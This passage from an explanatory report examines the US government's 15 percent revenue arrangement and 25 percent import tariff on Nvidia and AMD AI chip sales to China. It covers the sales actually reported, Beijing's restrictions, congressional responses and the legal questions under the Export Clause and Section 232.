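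The five senators and Jeanne Shaheen combined the two objections in a letter to Trump on 15 August. They urged him to reverse the sales and called the charge "a commission on a sale of AI-enabling technology" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Top Senate Democrats Warn Trump AI Chip Deal with China Raises Legal*, 2025). They asked him to say by 22 August how the government would collect and spend the money, and whether it was considering similar deals with other companies. Krishnamoorthi also demanded an explanation of the legal basis, which Moolenaar questioned too.

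Congress came closer to legislating in late 2026, but on the chip sales themselves rather than the payments. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). His was the last approval needed to include them, but Congress had yet to pass the package. The main bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. On 4 December Moolenaar and Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called for export-control legislation before the end of the year, in *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (House Select Committee on the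 CCP, 2026).

A ban of this kind would prevent a president from selling permission to export Blackwell chips while it lasted, but it would not settle whether the government may charge for licences to export weaker ones. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) connected the immediate pressure for the ban to a scandal involving Nvidia. That pressure did not come from the 2025 payment.

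Huang testified to the two House committees on 1 December. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had described the administration soliciting donations for a White House ballroom. Meeks also said that Nvidia donated shortly before Trump allowed the H200 sales (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026, *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*). When the committees published the transcript, he said it showed how far the administration had "put U.S. national security up for sale" (quoted in Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). His accusation followed testimony about the later H200 terms, not the 15 percent arrangement for the H20.

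## What was licensed, sold and paid

Nvidia sold about $60 million worth of H20s in China under its licences, although supporters and critics of the 15 percent arrangement argued as if it would sell billions of dollars' worth. AMD sold several times as much as Nvidia, but neither company is known to have paid the government under the arrangement.

### Nvidia's H20 sales

In its results for the quarter that ended in July 2025, published on 27 August, Nvidia reported no H20 sales to customers based in China and about $650 million in H20 sales to one customer outside China (Nvidia, 2025). The sales outside China were unrestricted, so the arrangement did not cover them.

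On its call with investors that day, NVIDIA said that a few Chinese customers had received licences in recent weeks but that it had not yet shipped any chips under them. It left the H20 out of its forecast for the next quarter. If the geopolitical problems eased, it thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter, according to a summary of the call by the software company VectorShift.

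Most of the expected orders never came. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* for the quarter that ended on 26 October reports about $50 million in H20 revenue under the licences, which was 2.5 percent of the low end of the August range.

Nvidia also changed its account of what the government wanted. In August it said officials expected 15 percent of the revenue from licensed H20 sales. In November it wrote that they expected "15% or more" of the revenue from licensed sales of "our products". The new wording set no upper limit and could cover other chips. Talks about the stronger H200 may already have been under way, since Trump announced terms for it, at 25 percent, soon afterwards. Nvidia still knew of no published regulation that required a payment.

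By February 2026 the total had barely changed. Nvidia reported about $60 million in licensed H20 sales in *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report. That was about 0.03 percent of its $215.9 billion revenue for the year. Before the licence requirement took effect in April 2025, Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in less than three months. In November, Nvidia had followed its description of the H20 licences with a sentence about the government's expectation of a payment. In February it omitted that sentence and went on to discuss the H200.

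### AMD's MI308 sales

In December 2025 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said publicly that the company would pay the 15 percent.

AMD disclosed in May 2026 that it had begun shipping MI308s under licence at the end of its 2025 financial year. It reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China for the last quarter of 2025, more than six times Nvidia's total for the H20, and forecast about $100 million for the following quarter. Its $800 million charge from spring 2025 had shrunk to a net charge of about $440 million for the whole year, as one would expect if AMD had sold chips it had already written off.

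AMD described the payment much as Nvidia had. It wrote in May that officials had said in August 2025 that they expected 15 percent of the revenue, and that the government had still not published a regulation. It warned that "any request for a percentage of the revenue" could lead to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that had no such arrangement. AMD's *Form 10-Q* for the quarter ended June 2026 contains the same warning.

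By May 2026 AMD had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of MI308s under licence, yet it still described a "request" for money as something that might happen, so it had probably not yet received a bill.

### What 15 percent would have come to

The sums below are hypothetical payments, calculated as 15 percent of the sales that the companies reported or forecast.

| Sales | Revenue | 15 percent of revenue |
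|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's licensed H20 sales, as reported in February 2026 | $60 million | $9 million |
| AMD's MI308 sales to China, last quarter of 2025 | $390 million | $58.5 million |
| AMD's MI308 forecast, first quarter of 2026 | $100 million | $15 million |
| H20 sales that Nvidia thought possible in one quarter | $2 billion to $5 billion | $300 million to $750 million |

The government's share of the sales the two companies reported would have been $67.5 million. The Wall Street estimate that circulated in August 2025 was about $2 billion.

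Neither company mentioned a payment when it discussed its Chinese export licences in August 2026, but this does not prove that none was made. Nvidia earned $31.9 billion in the quarter in which it sold most of its licensed H20s, and would have had no reason to list a $9 million payment separately. AMD's $58.5 million could also have gone unnoticed in its cost of sales, which came to about $10 billion in the first half of 2026. A payment would be just as hard to trace in government records, because officials never identified the account that would receive it.

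AMD's wording and the lack of a regulation suggest that the government never formally asked for the money. If so, neither company has anything to recover, so neither can bring the simplest kind of lawsuit, a claim for a refund.

### Why China bought so few H20s

Nvidia (2026) wrote in its August 2026 quarterly report that the United States had granted licences for the H20, but that Beijing had restricted sales and left the company unable to sell its stock.

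The trouble began partly in Washington, where legislators had proposed mandatory security features for AI chips. Nvidia warns investors that the government might demand tracking and throttling mechanisms that could disable a chip found in an unauthorized location. Chinese officials then asked publicly whether the H20 already had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia replied that it did not, but says the questions discouraged customers from buying. A Chinese cloud company had good reason to be cautious even if it believed Nvidia, because buying the H20 would have meant ignoring a public warning from its own government.

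On 15 September 2025 China's antitrust regulators made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions on which China approved its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. They said Nvidia had broken them by selling degraded products in China, which discriminated unfairly against Chinese customers. Nvidia had designed chips like the H20 to comply with American export controls, and now faced penalties in China for doing so. Selling anything better there without a licence would have exposed it to penalties in the United States.

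Nvidia also reports that the Chinese government encouraged customers to buy from domestic competitors and discouraged them from buying, importing or using the company's data-centre products, including those designed for China. A Chinese agency has endorsed new standards for data-centre chips, based on computing performance per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth. The H20 would probably do badly on the second measure because it has reduced arithmetic speed but fast memory.

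Nvidia has an interest in this account, because it argues that export controls have handed the Chinese market to its rivals. But Beijing's pressure is a more convincing explanation than the 15 percent charge for sales falling from billions of dollars a quarter to almost nothing. The charge cannot explain a fall that large, especially since Nvidia could have absorbed it on stock it had already written off. Beijing's pressure did not amount to a complete ban on American AI chips, since Chinese customers bought $390 million of MI308s from AMD in one quarter.

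The US government allowed H20 sales, but the Chinese government steered buyers elsewhere. This counts against the administration's claim that the sales would keep Chinese developers on American technology.

### How the H200 charge works

Huang told two House committees on 1 December 2026 that Trump first asked for 50 percent of the H200 sales, and that he himself proposed 15 percent and eventually accepted 25. These talks were separate from the August 2025 talks about the H20. Huang had stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive before the company's November results, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

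The government collects the 25 percent as an import tariff, although the chips are on their way to China:

1. BIS licenses Nvidia to sell H200s to a particular Chinese customer, on condition that the chips first go through an inspection in the United States.
2. Nvidia brings the chips into the United States from Asia, where its suppliers make them.
3. When the chips enter the country, they become subject to a 25 percent tariff, which Trump imposed in January 2026 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act. That law lets a president restrict imports on national security grounds.
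4. After the inspection, Nvidia ships the chips to China, if the Chinese government lets them in.

The two charges differ in almost every respect except their purpose:

| | 15 percent arrangement | 25 percent H200 charge |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | Nvidia or AMD, as the seller | The importer; Nvidia has been unable to pass any of the cost on to customers |
| Base | Revenue from licensed sales to China | The value of the chips when they enter the United States |
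| Legal instrument | None published | A Section 232 tariff, combined with an inspection condition in the export licence |
| Moment of collection | Never specified | Entry into the United States, before shipment to China |

If customs officials value an H200 at its sale price, the tariff on a $20,000 chip is $5,000. A 15 percent share of revenue would have been $3,000.

The tariff also shifts risk to Nvidia, because it is due before the chip leaves for China. Under the 15 percent arrangement, the government would have received nothing unless Nvidia made a sale. Under the tariff, Nvidia could owe money on a chip that Beijing then refuses to let in. When Nvidia described the first H200 licence in February 2026, it did not yet know whether China would allow any imports.

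AMD's filings indicate that the tariff does not apply to the MI308. They link the inspection and the 25 percent tariff to the MI325, a more powerful chip for which AMD received some licences in February 2026. For the MI308, they still describe only the expectation of a 15 percent payment. An import tariff would not apply to MI308s shipped directly from Asia to China anyway. AMD could therefore face a 25 percent tariff on the MI325 and a 15 percent payment on the MI308, for which no rule has yet been published.

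### Whether an import tariff escapes the Export Clause

The tariff avoids one of the main objections to the 15 percent arrangement, that Congress never authorised it. Section 232, the law behind the tariff, explicitly mentions duties, and the Supreme Court's 2026 decision against Trump's emergency tariffs concerned a different law.

The constitutional question is harder. The government's best argument is that an H200 is an import when it reaches an American port, whatever its owner plans to do with it, and the Export Clause does not protect imports. The tariff is due at that point, and the chip's journey from the United States to China begins only after the inspection.

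A challenger would reply that the chip is making a single journey from Taiwan to a Chinese buyer named in an export licence, with a stop in the United States that the government ordered. Nvidia has no commercial reason to make that stop. Under the IBM ruling, the result would depend on whether an H200 is already in the course of export when it lands. The challenger's case would be stronger if the government exempted the same chips from the tariff when American buyers kept them, because the charge would then fall mainly on exports. The government also could not argue, as it could for H20s shipped directly from Taiwan, that the chips never left a US state.

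Section 232 is meant to address imports that threaten national security, for example by making the country dependent on foreign suppliers. It is hard to see how chips pose such a threat if they enter only because the government requires it and then leave again. Courts may still be reluctant to second-guess a president on national security.

Huang's testimony helps anyone challenging the tariff. If he and Trump settled on 25 percent as the price of permission to sell, the tariff looks like a way of collecting that price. This would also support the argument that the charge breaks ECRA's ban on licence fees, a question the Congressional Research Service considered open. The tariff still has a much better legal basis than the 15 percent arrangement, because the government can point to a statute and a published order. Its weakness is that the statute and the order both depend on treating the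 chips as imports.

Nvidia would have standing to challenge the tariff if it paid as the importer, but it would have as little reason to sue as it had over the 15 percent arrangement.

### What happened to the H200

The United States licensed nearly 580,000 H200s for sale to China, but by August 2026 Nvidia had shipped only a fraction of what its licences allowed, again citing restrictions by the Chinese government. It had also taken a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 stock and purchase commitments. In the quarter that ended in July, shipments to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20 and H200, made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, or under $890 million.

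Sales then rose sharply. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, according to Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. That was about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, the sales would amount to about 96,000 chips, a sixth of the number licensed.

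If all of these were H200s and customs officials valued them at their sale price, the tariff would have been $600 million, nearly nine times what 15 percent of the reported H20 and MI308 sales would have raised. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chips to China, and its forecast for the following quarter includes no data-centre computing revenue from the country.
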